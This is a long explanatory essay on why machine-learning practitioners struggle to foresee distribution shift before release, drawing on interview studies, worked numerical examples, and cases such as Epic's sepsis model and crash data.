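# Why machine-learning practitioners struggle to anticipate out-of-distribution data

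## What does it mean to anticipate out-of-distribution data?

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To catch fraudulent payments, for example, a developer collects past payments, labels each one with the correct answer (fraudulent or not), and runs a procedure that adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs mostly match the labels. The model is then used on new payments, for which nobody yet knows the answer. Hospitals use such models to read scans, utilities to forecast demand, and carmakers to recognise road signs. Practitioners are the people who build, test, deploy or maintain these models as part of their job.

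A model of this kind works well only if the new cases resemble the old ones. The distribution of a body of data is how often each kind of input and outcome occurs in it. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the data used to train a model and that of the data it receives in use. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data are inputs that are absent from the training distribution or very rare in it. Anticipating OOD data means reasoning before release about which shifts are likely and how they would affect the model. Practitioners find this hard for several reasons, some of which stem from the idea itself.

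### What a test score promises

Builders usually split their labelled examples into a training set, which they use to fit the model, and a held-out test set, which they use only to test it. A model that has merely memorised its training examples will do badly on the test set, so builders can use the test score to tell memorising from learning. They then deploy the model, which means releasing it into real use.

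For the score to carry over to deployment, one more condition has to hold. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, give it in the usual notation. Write f for the model and L for the loss, the penalty for a wrong answer. The builders want to know the true risk, which is the average loss over the cases the model will really face:

R_true(f) = E( L(f(X), Y) )

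They cannot compute it, because nobody knows the distribution over which that average runs. What they can compute is the empirical risk, the average over the n examples they have:

R_emp(f) = (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

With enough examples the empirical figure approaches the true one, provided that the examples come from the same distribution as the cases in use. Call the distribution behind the test set P and the one in deployment Q, and the trouble is easy to locate:

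R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + ( R_Q(f) − R_P(f) )

A larger test set makes the estimate of R_P more precise but does not affect the term in brackets, which the shift creates. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, describes the matching condition as a contract that deployment often breaks, and adds that perfect behaviour on the training inputs need not constrain what the model does on other inputs.

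Practitioners describe a held-out score as a measure of "generalization", but as Chasalow and Levy (2021) point out in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, this means generalising to more data from the same distribution. The term tends to hide that condition. A random split makes the test set representative of the original dataset, but no way of splitting the dataset can show whether it is representative of the clinic or the road where the model will be used. Chasalow and Levy quote the statistician David Hand, who judged the assumption of matching distributions "perhaps more often incorrect than correct".

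### How data shift

Textbooks sort shifts by which part of the distribution moves. Let x stand for an input and y for its correct answer.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the relation between input and answer, P(y|x), stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. Many of the causes they list are mundane, such as a camera that has started to blur, more fog than the designers allowed for, or a software module that assumes Celsius in a system that uses Fahrenheit.

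Under label shift, the distribution of labels, P(y), changes, while the distribution of inputs for each label, P(x|y), stays the same. Suppose 60% of people with flu have a cough and 10% of everyone else does. When 5% of a clinic's visitors have flu, a visitor with a cough has a 24% chance of having it. In an epidemic, when 30% of visitors have flu, that chance rises to 72%. A model that learned the old odds will now miss cases, even though the symptoms of flu haven't changed.

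Under concept shift, the correct answer for a given input changes. Hodge and colleagues describe a label whose definition changes as new knowledge comes in. An example from Tamang and colleagues also seems to fit. Models that predict electricity demand from the hour, temperature and humidity become inaccurate once households and firms adopt renewable energy, presumably because the same hour and weather no longer lead to the same demand.

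These definitions are not fully settled, and two surveys from the same year differ on them. Hodge and colleagues keep P(x) fixed under concept shift, while Tamang and colleagues allow it to change too. Hodge and colleagues also use the appearance of a category missing from the training data as an example of label shift, but Tamang and colleagues classify it as "semantic shift", their other name for concept shift.

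The distinction still matters to anyone planning a release, as an invented example shows. A model serves two groups of customers. It is right 95% of the time on group A and 70% of the time on group B. If w is the share of customers who belong to A, overall accuracy is

w × 95% + (1 − w) × 70%

A model scores 92.5% on a test set that is 90% group A and 10% group B. Then the company runs a campaign aimed at group B, the mix becomes 50/50, and accuracy drops to 82.5%. Anyone who had guessed the new mix could have calculated this drop without future data, using the model's accuracy on each group in the old test set. Even a rough guess would have helped. If group B made up between 30% and 60% of customers, accuracy would be between 87.5% and 80%.

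If the relation between input and answer changes in group A too, and accuracy there falls to 80%, overall accuracy becomes 75%. The formula still works, but the 80% can't be found from the test set, which records the old relation. A forecaster could assume a fall to 80% and compute the result, but that assumption would have to be based on knowledge of the customers rather than on the data. Unlabelled data from deployment would show the new mix but not the new accuracy in group A.

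Practitioners can easily overlook that even the easier calculation works only if the company has recorded who belongs to which group and the new members of B resemble the old ones. If the test set has 1,000 cases, only 100 of them come from B, so the 70% accuracy for B is uncertain by about nine points either way, and about half of that uncertainty carries over to the forecast for a 50/50 mix. If the campaign brings in a group C that is missing from the test set, which is OOD data in the strict sense, there is no accuracy figure for C to put into the formula.

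### One term, several meanings

Not everyone uses the term strictly. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) call OOD detection "notoriously ill-defined" because earlier researchers used it to mean detecting new categories, while later ones used it to mean detecting failures. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticize the definition itself. Under the standard definition, data are OOD whenever their distribution differs from that of the training data. The 50/50 mix above is therefore OOD, even though the model has seen members of both groups. Two real datasets hardly ever have identical distributions, so nearly every deployment counts as OOD, and a team can't use the term to work out where to look.

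Farquhar and Gal instead distinguish four types: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. Judging by their names, a transformed distribution is the old data after some alteration, such as the corrupted test images, with their original labels, that Mukhoti (2023) describes in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection*. A related distribution would come from a different but similar source; Hodge and colleagues mention a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain. The complement is whatever the training categories leave out, such as the fox that Tamang and colleagues imagine showing to a classifier for cats and dogs. Synthetic distributions are artificial, and the pictures from image generators that *Expecting The Unexpected* (2023) includes among its test cases seem to be an example.

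Suppose a manager tells a team with a model for chest X-rays to "consider OOD data" before release. One engineer adds blur and noise to the test images. Another asks a second hospital for scans. A third checks what happens when somebody uploads a picture of a knee, and a fourth uses a generator to produce unusual lungs. Each has done what the manager asked and can report that the team has dealt with OOD data. Farquhar and Gal worry that people may believe they have made progress on OOD data without realising that it holds only in limited cases. None of the four engineers has asked whether radiologists are about to change the criteria for a diagnosis. That would be concept shift, and the images themselves would look ordinary. Farquhar and Gal offer researchers a template for stating which shifts their work considers. A manager could similarly specify which change the team should consider.

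The term is also ambiguous about what the data are *out of*. Safety engineers define an operational design domain, the conditions under which a system is meant to work. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside the design domain. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the training images may contain too few examples for the model to learn it. The model may miss another European sign because of the training settings its developers chose. All three signs are OOD in some sense, but they seem to call for different remedies, respectively keeping the car out of China, collecting more images, and training the model better.

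In *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems*, Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2025) asked 30 practitioners about six pieces of jargon, and "out-of-distribution data" was among the three they found hardest to understand and communicate. In answer to another question, 17 of the 30 ranked an option that combined OOD data with "training-serving skew" among their top five problems with models in production. Engineers often use "training-serving skew" to mean a mismatch between how they process data in training and in live use, so the 17 may have had quite different problems in mind. Both questions relate only indirectly to anticipation, since neither was about foreseeing a shift before release.

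The word "representative", which teams use when they want to avoid these problems, is itself ambiguous. Chasalow and Levy find that it can mean a proportionate match with the population or, for some writers, equal coverage of every subgroup. In the two-group example, the same model scores 92.5% on a proportionate test set and 82.5% on one that covers both groups equally.

### Anticipating, detecting, monitoring

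Some of the confusion arises because three different jobs share this vocabulary. Anticipation happens before release and results in a judgement people can act on. For example, if the second hospital will send older patients and the model does worse on them, the team should collect more scans from older patients or keep the model out of that hospital for now.

A run-time detector checks each input and flags unusual ones. In the baseline method, which Abdelkader and colleagues adopt, the detector flags an input when the probability the model assigns to its top answer falls below a threshold. This probability can be misleading because the model can choose only among its own categories. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, observe that a classifier for cats and dogs may put an airplane in one of the two classes with high confidence,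 and they see no simple fix. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a safety-critical system needs to discard wrong predictions, which is different from discarding unusual inputs. Group B supports their argument, because the model was trained on inputs like these and a good detector would pass them, but the model is wrong about 30% of them.

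Detection may make anticipation partly unnecessary. Hodge and colleagues note in their review that developers often do not know in advance what will be OOD, and that some detectors draw a boundary around the familiar data and flag whatever falls outside, so nobody has to guess what OOD data will look like. But they also place much of the work at the specification stage, where people set the expected bounds on rain or wind speed, state what false-alarm rate they will accept, and decide how a flag should lead to human intervention or a safe fallback. Someone has to think about the likely shifts to make those choices.

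Monitoring, finally, means measuring a model's inputs, outputs and errors after release. It covers the data stream as a whole and leads to an alarm or a repair. The central difficulty, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026), is that true labels often come late or never, so practitioners track shifts in the input data instead, and these do not show how the model's accuracy has changed. In the two-group example, a monitor without labels would detect the move from 90/10 to 50/50 but would most likely miss the fall from 95% to 80% in group A, because that group's inputs look unchanged.

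### What interviews can and cannot establish

Most of the evidence on how practitioners handle these jobs comes from interviews. These are usually semi-structured, which means the researcher works from a script of open questions and follows up on whatever seems promising. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) reports interviews with 18 engineers, each of whom had been responsible for a model in production. The researchers asked about their workflow and daily difficulties, and chose engineers from different companies and applications to find themes that recur across organisations.

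Recruitment often depends on who sees the invitation and has an hour to spare. *Towards a Non-Ideal Methodological Framework for Responsible ML* (2024) advertised for participants by email, on social media and in internal forums, newsletters and mailing lists, screened out people who did not suit the study, and paid the remaining 22 people 30 Canadian dollars each. After the interviews, researchers tag passages in the transcripts with short labels, called codes, and group the codes into themes. For example, *AI Education in a Mirror* (2025), a study of the difficulties that AI experts in industry and universities report, has a code for "Domain Knowledge Gaps" and another for models that rest on mistaken assumptions about users. Coding takes judgement, because an engineer's remark that "we never had data from the night shift" could go under limited data or under failure to foresee a distribution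 shift, and a research team that has no code for the second will file it under the first.

Researchers commonly stop interviewing when new interviews no longer yield new codes, a point known as saturation. In the responsible-ML study, after a few rounds, the interviewers began to hear fewer new things about what constrained people's choice of methods, so they rewrote the script to ask about other topics. Saturation therefore depends on the questions and on the kind of people who answered the advertisement. Different questions, or participants from another industry, might well yield new codes.

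A set of 18 or 22 interviews can show that an obstacle exists, because one credible and detailed account is enough for that. It can also show how the obstacle works, because the interviewer can keep asking what happened next. If an obstacle affects one practitioner in ten, 18 randomly chosen interviewees will include at least one who has met it about 85% of the time. If it affects one in fifty, the chance is only about 30%, so when no interviewee mentions a problem, that is weak evidence that it is absent.

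These samples are a poor guide to how common an obstacle is. Suppose 12 of the 18 describe the same one. Under random sampling, the share in the whole profession could plausibly lie anywhere from about 44% to 84%, and these samples are not random, so the uncertainty is greater still. Surveys reach more people, but a larger sample can still be skewed. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) draws on 91 respondents and contrasts itself with earlier studies that relied on a small number of interviews. Abdelkader and colleagues found their respondents through LinkedIn, Reddit and mailing lists and encouraged them to pass the survey on; 85 people consented, 33 finished, and the researchers kept 30, three of whom had never deployed a model. Counting across publications does not help much either. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*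 (2026), a review that includes eight interview sources, lists tracing root causes and gaps in organisation and skills as the most frequently reported challenges in monitoring. That ranking reflects what researchers asked about and wrote up, as well as what practitioners run into.

The studies just described have two further limits as evidence about anticipation. They covered workflows, methods, monitoring or difficulties in general, so what they show about foreseeing shift is mostly incidental. Practitioners also tend to remember the shifts that somebody noticed. They may not mention a change they foresaw and collected the right data for, and they cannot report a failure that nobody has detected. Teams with undetected failures may not be rare, since 19 of the 30 respondents to Abdelkader and colleagues named silent failure, in which a model gives wrong answers without any error or warning,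 among their main problems in production.

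## How do teams look for failures before release?

In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) gave 18 practitioners the same faulty model and recorded what each one looked for, instead of asking about past projects. One of the faults they planted was a distribution shift.

That makes their study the closest available to a direct test of anticipation. A search of computer-science preprints found no study that asked practitioners directly how they anticipate OOD data, though medical or trade journals may contain one. Several interview studies come close. For *Zeno* (2023), a tool for examining how models behave, researchers interviewed 18 practitioners about common challenges in evaluation. For *Angler* (2023), they interviewed Apple employees who develop or evaluate models. The production engineers in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*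 answered questions about evaluation before deployment, among other topics. None of these interviews probably required participants to discuss distribution shift.

### A model with planted faults

The 18 participants worked for 17 organisations as data scientists, data engineers or software engineers, and all had at least three years' experience. Seven had developed computer-vision models for more than four years, seven had done so for less time, and four had built only a few. Each interview lasted about an hour.

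The interviewers described a company that wants to help blind people understand the rooms they are in. An intern has built a classifier that sorts photographs into bathrooms, bedrooms, dining rooms, kitchens and living rooms. He collected images through Google, added flipped, cropped and brightened copies, and used them all to adapt a network already trained on a large public image collection. He has since left, and the participant must decide whether to deploy the model or improve it first. Participants received the test accuracy, a table of the model's errors and some sample images with its predictions, and described aloud what they would do.

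An image search for kitchens tends to return professional, high-resolution pictures of stylish rooms, while the finished system would receive everyday snapshots that blind people take at home. The interviewers showed only the web images, but they stressed where these came from and where the later ones would come from. They also planted misleading details. For example, among the sample kitchens, only the misclassified one contained stools, suggesting that the model might rely more on stools than on ovens.

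### From the score to the pictures

Participants typically started with the confusion matrix, a table showing how often the model mistakes each class for each of the others. Most looked for the rooms the model mixed up most often. Two experienced participants preferred to start with the rarest errors because they thought they could learn more from hard cases.

The experienced participants then tried changing the model, such as its architecture or training settings, and checked how many images each class had. They examined the content of the images last. One explained that he could assume without looking that kitchens and dining rooms share furniture. Less experienced participants examined the data sooner, partly because they did not know how to change the model.

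When participants did open the images, they usually compared slices of the test set, which are groups of cases with something in common, such as all the kitchens the model called dining rooms. Some also used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the model's answer. They used these to form guesses, for example that the model had failed on an unusual bed and needed more unusual beds to learn from. Only three participants tested a guess directly, for instance by masking part of an image to see whether the answer changed. The others mostly planned to correct the data or the model, retrain, and see whether the results improved.

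All of this work starts from errors on the web images. Suppose the model correctly classifies 80% of web images and 55% of home snapshots. An engineer notices that it confuses kitchens with dining rooms, adds several hundred more catalogue photos of kitchens, and raises accuracy on web images to 90%. Accuracy on home snapshots may hardly change, and the team wouldn't know because the test set contains none. Someone has to look for the shift without a bad score to prompt them, which Balayn and colleagues call proactive debugging.

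### Who noticed the shift

Two of the 18 raised the problem. One said that the training images were always very bright but a phone picture taken in cloudy weather would be dark, and planned to find another dataset to test on. The other guessed that the images came from catalogues and did not expect the model to work well in people's houses.

Six participants worried about "unknown unknowns", cases the model gets wrong with high confidence. Others had not considered such failures, or thought they were unimportant. Several said they did not care about distribution shifts because they would try to collect a representative training set anyway.

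This last answer is partly right. A team that photographed a few hundred ordinary homes would have dealt with much of the shift, whether or not it used the term. But the intern's dataset already existed, and replacing it with a representative one requires the same judgement about future users that these participants thought they could skip.

One participant observed that people and cultures differ in what they call a kitchen or a dining room. Balayn and colleagues treat this as a question of fairness. It also looks like concept shift, since the same photograph could have a different correct label in another country. Brighter or more varied photographs would not solve this problem.

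The count of two out of 18 is better evidence of what practitioners look for unprompted than of what they can foresee, because the interviewers recorded what participants raised themselves. If asked whether photographs from blind users' homes might look different, most participants would presumably have said yes. Three quarters of those with moderate or long experience of computer vision discussed proactive debugging only when prompted, which suggests that many could do it but did not do it by habit. On a real project, participants would have had weeks rather than an hour, and perhaps a colleague who knew the users. But they would also have had competing demands, and probably no one repeatedly stressing where the images came from.

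This is weak evidence about whether experience helps practitioners notice a shift. The paper places both participants who noticed the shift in its most experienced group, which contained seven of the 18 participants. If experience made no difference, both would belong to that group about 14% of the time by chance. Elsewhere, the paper labels both of them as relative beginners.

### Where ideas about future inputs came from

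Participants who looked for a distribution shift compared the training images with what Balayn and colleagues call "imaginary deployment data", or searched for more varied images where they could. None had taken a course that taught a procedure for handling failures, and they relied on earlier projects, conversations with colleagues and the occasional blog post.

Of the two who noticed the shift, one imagined poor light and the other ordinary furniture. In their quoted answers, neither mentions that a blind person may be unable to check the framing and could send a picture of half a doorway or the ceiling. Somebody who had watched blind people use a camera might have thought of this first. A team that foresees only poor light may darken its web images, retest, and wrongly conclude that it has dealt with the difference between the web and the home.

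Other participants made assumptions about deployment without seeming to regard them as forecasts. One was willing to tolerate an error on a strange-looking bathroom because, he said, such bathrooms were "one out of 1,000,000". Nothing in the scenario supported this estimate of how often they would appear in use. If such bathrooms are standard in a city where the company finds customers, the error will be common there.

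Participants often found hidden faults by accident, while studying a picture the model had got wrong. This can reveal a misleading detail such as the stools, but it could not reveal failures on home snapshots, because the test set contained none.

### Deciding that a model is ready

Participants gave widely varying answers when the interviewers asked how they would know the model was ready for release. One wanted accuracy above 95% because the users were blind and safety came first. Others would have compared the model with earlier ones, or with how often people agree with each other about the same pictures. Some left the decision to domain experts or to whoever had requested the model. No participant could say precisely how serious each type of failure was, or how much of one they would accept to reduce another. One said he no longer looked at saliency maps once a model reached 99.9% accuracy.

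A model could pass a 95% threshold on web images and still fail in homes, so teams have to specify the test data along with the threshold, for example 95% on 300 photographs that blind people have taken in their own homes. Even 300 photographs would leave an uncertainty of about two and a half points either way, but that is small compared with the error from testing on the wrong kind of picture. Getting the photographs is the hard part, and Balayn and colleagues mention contracts and privacy among the obstacles.

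### Products built on language models

Many teams now build products with a large language model (LLM) trained by another company instead of training their own model. An LLM is trained on a vast amount of text and produces written answers to written requests. Teams access it over the internet and guide it with a prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary language.

A team that uses a model from an outside supplier has no training data of its own from which to set aside a test set. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) write that practitioners on such teams have to create test data "out of nothing". The researchers interviewed 19 people between February and May 2025, at organisations ranging from tiny startups to Fortune 500 companies. Most of them worked with models from outside suppliers.

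*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that past conversations alone cannot identify the process that will produce future ones, because what a person types next into a chatbot depends on what they want, what the model has just written, how the interface looks and what task they are doing. A team can assign a probability to every possible message, but this gives it no reason to think that users will follow those probabilities. Without such a reason, the team cannot defend any interpretation of the average score on a benchmark. In the notation used earlier, it can measure R_P precisely, but P is invented. The argument applies most strongly to open-ended conversation. A program that summarises call-centre dialogues probably receives much the same kind of text from week to week, so its developers can learn more from old records.

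Of the 19 practitioners, 12 described "vibe checks", in which they tried some inputs and judged the answers by feel. Some did this quite systematically. A designer of a creative-writing assistant kept a large spreadsheet of prompts for different characters, read the answers aloud and marked them on whether they sounded like a real person. Seventeen collected feedback from users, before or after launch, and 15 worked with domain experts, such as lawyers who checked legal answers. Thirteen tried automated tests, but participants found general benchmarks of little use for their own products. Some teams launched without any evaluation.

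Thirteen participants also had trouble choosing an evaluation method. Van der Maden and colleagues' examples include difficulty imagining what users will ask and tests that cover only the "happy path", where users behave as the designers expect. These are the study's most direct references to anticipation, but the 13 is a total for the whole category, so it is unclear how many participants had either problem.

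One participant's team tested a chatbot with a varied group of users, and a young Black woman found it patronising, though the team had not. The developers could have kept trying the same inputs without discovering this, because they were judging the answers by their own reactions.

van der Maden and colleagues defend vibe checks as a necessary adaptation to language models, since human judgement picks up qualities that the usual metrics miss. Earlier researchers had treated reliance on manual testing as a weakness or a burden. The defence is convincing as far as judging answers goes, because no formula can say whether a fictional character sounds right. It is less convincing about coverage. A tester with perfect judgement will still miss every failure that follows from a question nobody thought to ask.

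For *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) interviewed five practitioners, whose products included banking chatbots and a system that turns ordinary language into database queries. The test cases were often just a list in a shared document, but people had put some thought into them. Teams working on database queries sorted their examples into easy, medium and hard. Teams with customer-facing products included irrelevant and nonsensical requests because they knew that real users "try anything", and some companies tested for abusive language or mentions of a client's competitors. An irrelevant question to a banking chatbot comes from outside the product's intended domain, so these practitioners were anticipating one kind of OOD data, even if they would not have used the term.

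The developers did not expect to foresee every case. Colleagues, testers and early users kept finding ones that nobody had foreseen, and each time the developers added a rule to the prompt. For everyday changes they relied on a "gut-check" of a few answers, because a full human review was too slow. One participant's team could do one only about once a month.

In another team, three developers spent an hour or two typing in roughly 100 queries and settled on the prompt if the results looked good. Suppose that one real request in 200 is of a kind the product handles badly. A random sample of 100 real requests would have about a 39% chance of including at least one. With 10,000 requests a day, the product would receive about 50 on its first day. The developers' queries were also not a random sample of real requests. If none of the three would phrase a question in a way that triggers the problem,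 another thousand queries from them might not reveal it either.

The older pattern seems to persist in several respects. Teams still work informally, imagine their users, and learn about many failures by chance or from the users themselves. The standard for release is still vague. One of the 19 practitioners asked colleagues whether they would withdraw a product that scored badly, and nobody answered. The main difference is that users and experts appear to take a larger part in testing. The evidence is hard to compare, though, because Balayn's participants worked through an invented case in an hour, while the later ones described their own jobs. The samples are small, but a much larger study at Microsoft, with 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, supports the same conclusion. Van der Maden and colleagues report that only about 36% there had proper evaluation mechanisms.

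Teams working with language models also struggle to turn test results into improvements, the problem that gives the paper its title. Practitioners described this in 17 of the 19 interviews. A poor answer may come from the prompt, the model, its settings or the component that retrieves documents for it, and a low score does not show which. So a team can foresee a kind of question, test it, see the product fail and still not know what to change. One participant recalled teams that found problems late, released the product anyway and promised to deal with them afterwards.

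### Tools that widen the search

Some tools help a team examine data it already has. With Zeno, developers can divide a dataset into slices and record how the model behaves on each. *DeepLens* (2023) presents a tool for exploring OOD text, which its developers tested with 24 programmers: 20 graduate students, three professional developers and a data scientist. Each participant used both the full tool and a version without two of its displays, one that shows clusters of texts and one that highlights parts of them. The researchers chose the OOD texts for each task beforehand, so the experiment can show whether the two displays help people explore unfamiliar text they already have, but not whether they would have thought of such text unaided, which is closer to what the room-classifier scenario required. Twenty of the 24 had already heard of OOD data or distribution shift, which may not be true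 of a typical product team.

A language model can supply inputs that nobody on the team has thought of. Lee and Kahng built a system that reads the developer's prompt and generates requests that the prompt may handle badly. The developer marks a wrong answer and gives a reason, and the system generates three similar requests to check whether the reason holds more generally. It then suggests a change to the prompt and adds all the marked cases to a test set.

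They tried it with 16 university students, who spent up to ten minutes on each of two tasks, writing moderation rules for a campus forum and for a restaurant-review site. For one task they had the full system, and for the other they had to invent test comments themselves. The results favoured the full system:

| | Full system | Students' own test comments |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of test set | 14.2 | 7.9 |
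| Share of test comments that exposed a failure | 52% | 27% |
| Share of 24 content categories covered | 58% | 49% |
| Agreement with the student's own judgements on real posts (F1) | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The researchers supplied three comments at the start of each task. If the students kept them, they thought of only about five more in ten minutes, which suggests this work is slow without help.

In a separate simulation, 64% of the system's comments exposed a failure, compared with 3% when the researchers asked a model for typical user inputs. The higher rate is less impressive because the system was meant to produce difficult comments. Neither figure measures how often real users would write such comments. The generator and the model under test also both belonged to Google's Gemini 2.5 family, so they may share some blind spots.

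The last row of the table is the most useful because it uses 20 posts from a real student forum and 20 from a real review site. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of unacceptable posts that the model catches with the share of flagged posts that are unacceptable. The gain suggests that the system helped with comments it had not generated. But the system also proposed changes to the prompt's wording, so the better test cases may account for only part of the gain.

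Lee and Kahng also cite results for CheckList, an earlier tool that testers use to vary an input and build large sets of tests. Teams that used it found substantially more bugs worth fixing than teams that tested ad hoc.

Written checklists take less work than any of these. *DC-Check* (2022) offers one that covers data at each stage of a model's development. For deployment, its advice includes retraining on recent data when the relation between input and answer changes, and creating extra examples when only the mix of inputs changes. This helps a team that has already detected a shift more than one trying to foresee it. The advice itself is also not evidence that teams who follow it find more failures. To test that fairly, researchers could give the room classifier to some teams with the checklist and to others without it, then count how many in each group ask about photographs from people's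 homes.

A participant in van der Maden and colleagues' study preferred to start from the harm. His team used system-theoretic process analysis, a method in which engineers list the outcomes they want to avoid, work out which hazards could lead to them, turn these hazards into requirements and write tests for each requirement. For the room classifier, engineers might begin with a blind person touching a hot stove because the system has called the kitchen a bedroom. They would then ask when the model would fail to recognise a kitchen, and would fairly quickly think of dim light and badly framed pictures. With this method, nobody has to begin by listing every possible photograph. However, this is one practitioner's recommendation, and it works only if somebody on the team knows enough about the users to work out when the model would fail.

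Balayn and colleagues also listed the questions practitioners ask when they look for failures. One is whether the test set covers the full range of situations the model can encounter in deployment. They note that researchers had given this question little attention, either in studies of practice or in technical work.

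## Why do teams rarely see the data their model will meet?

A few hundred photographs from blind people's homes would have resolved most of the doubt about the room classifier. Teams on real projects often can't get this kind of data. The cases may not have happened yet, or a customer may have records of them but refuse to share. Some events destroy the equipment that should record them, and for some records nobody ever learns the correct answer.

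Several of these obstacles affected a model that hundreds of American hospitals use. Epic Systems, which sells software for medical records, released it in 2018 to warn staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs.

### Data that do not exist yet

Epic built the first version of its sepsis prediction model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Researchers in Michigan later tested the model on patient records from 2018 and 2019, which did not exist in 2015. Developers in this position use old records and judge what may change before the model is used. A company with a similar product already in use can test on data closer to what the new model will meet, as OpenAI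 does when it tests a new model on past traffic, but a new kind of product has no past traffic.

Some deployment data exist only because of the model. An alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics or a blood culture sooner. The first version of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotics as an input, and researchers often use the same orders to decide later who had sepsis, so an alert can alter both the inputs and the labels. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, call this a widely recognised problem with no standard solution. They tested the second version at four US health systems and found no significant change in sepsis rates after its release. But all four had already been using alerts from the first version, so a hospital installing its first alert system has less reason to expect stable data.

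### Data that belong to somebody else

Existing records are often out of reach too. For example, hospitals hold the patient records, while a software company builds the model. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023) explain in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* why hospitals hesitate to share. A hospital may be liable if someone steals or misuses the records, and it may lose the public's trust. Laws such as the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act in the United States and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in the European Union also constrain sharing. Before it shares the records, the hospital has to convert them to a common format, remove identifying details, and review and license the result. If the model succeeds, the hospital may benefit much less than the developer, despite taking more of the risk.

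Even when privacy law allows a team to use data, it can delay access until after the team has to release its model. Hospitals that want to share data typically need a formal agreement, and Karargyris and colleagues write that reaching one often takes several months or more.

Teams have similar trouble inside their own companies. Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organisations between April and June 2026 for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*. Nine of the 16 worked on cars or other safety-critical systems. The interviews were about data quality, so they offer only incidental evidence about foreseeing shifts. Participants described teams that each looked after one data source, model or check, with nobody responsible for the chain connecting them. One said that the data "was not created for how we use it".

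A team can get permission to use another department's data and still lack what it needs. Suppose a manufacturer wants to predict when its machines will fail. The repair department records every repair, but only for invoicing, so it stores the replaced part and the price and deletes the sensor readings from the days before. The team can count past failures but has no data on how a machine behaves when it is about to fail.

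Contracts and legal doubts can also stop a team from using data it already has. One of Gopinath and colleagues' participants, who worked on training data for a large language model, accepted only lawful content with a permissive licence or an explicit contract, and spoke of "the impossibility of knowing what is legal data and what's illegal data". If a company excludes every doubtful text, its training data will probably contain less about some subjects, but users will still ask about them. Another participant pointed out that a person can demand deletion under the GDPR, yet deleting a record does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it. This may make companies reluctant to train on customer data at all. The concern varies by industry, as automotive participants in the study gave calibration and representativeness priority over the GDPR.

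### Events that leave no record

Some cases are rare. A test fleet of 50 cars, each driving 100 kilometres a day, will encounter a once-per-million-kilometres event about twice a year. If the event is a child running in front of the car, the team can't stage it with a real child to get more examples.

A product owner who analysed data from vehicle fleets told Gopinath and colleagues that the most severe crashes destroy the hardware that should record them. A team can therefore study 10,000 crashes and believe it understands crashes, even though it lacks data on the worst 10%, which account for 95% of fatal accidents.

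These are probably round figures, but they show how misleading such a dataset can be. If the 10,000 recorded crashes are 90% of the total, about 1,100 are missing. Suppose 100 of all these crashes were fatal, and the records contain five of them. The team would estimate that one crash in 2,000 is fatal, when the true figure is about one in 111. More driving would not help, because new severe crashes would destroy their records too. The team might turn to police or hospital records, but those also belong to somebody else.

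The same participant used artificial scenarios to cover rare cases. Simulation avoids the danger, but its value depends on what the designers already know. Another participant warned that synthetic data generated from a few real samples clusters around those samples. If a team generated severe crashes by varying mild ones, the results might all resemble mild crashes. The team would have more data but would still learn little about fatal crashes.

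### Labels that come late or never

A team may have the right inputs but lack the correct answers, or labels. Late labels make it harder to test a model before release and to monitor it afterward. A bank that wants to test a model on completed five-year loans has to use customers who applied at least five years ago. If it uses recent applicants instead, it does not yet know which of them will repay. It will never know whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

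Sepsis labels have both problems. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that doctors can be certain of sepsis afterwards but are often unsure while it is developing. Some cases never receive a label. Wong and colleagues' four-system study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, so it did not count untreated cases.

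In an invented example, 100 patients develop sepsis, and doctors treat 80 and miss 20. The model flags 60 of the 80 and five of the 20, so it catches 65% of cases. But the records count only the 80 treated patients as sepsis cases, so it appears to catch 75%. They also count its five most useful warnings, the ones for patients the doctors missed, as false alarms. Evaluation on these records therefore favours a model that reproduces the doctors' judgement and underrates one that detects cases they miss.

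### Saying which data are needed

Even a team with money and permission has to decide which data to collect. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports ten interviews about this. Two were with academics who had also worked in industry, and the rest were with people from five companies in areas such as cars, telecommunications and industrial cameras. The researchers asked about writing specifications for safety-critical models rather than about forecasting shifts, but a data specification contains a forecast. For example, a team that orders a fifth of its images taken in rain has judged how much rain will matter.

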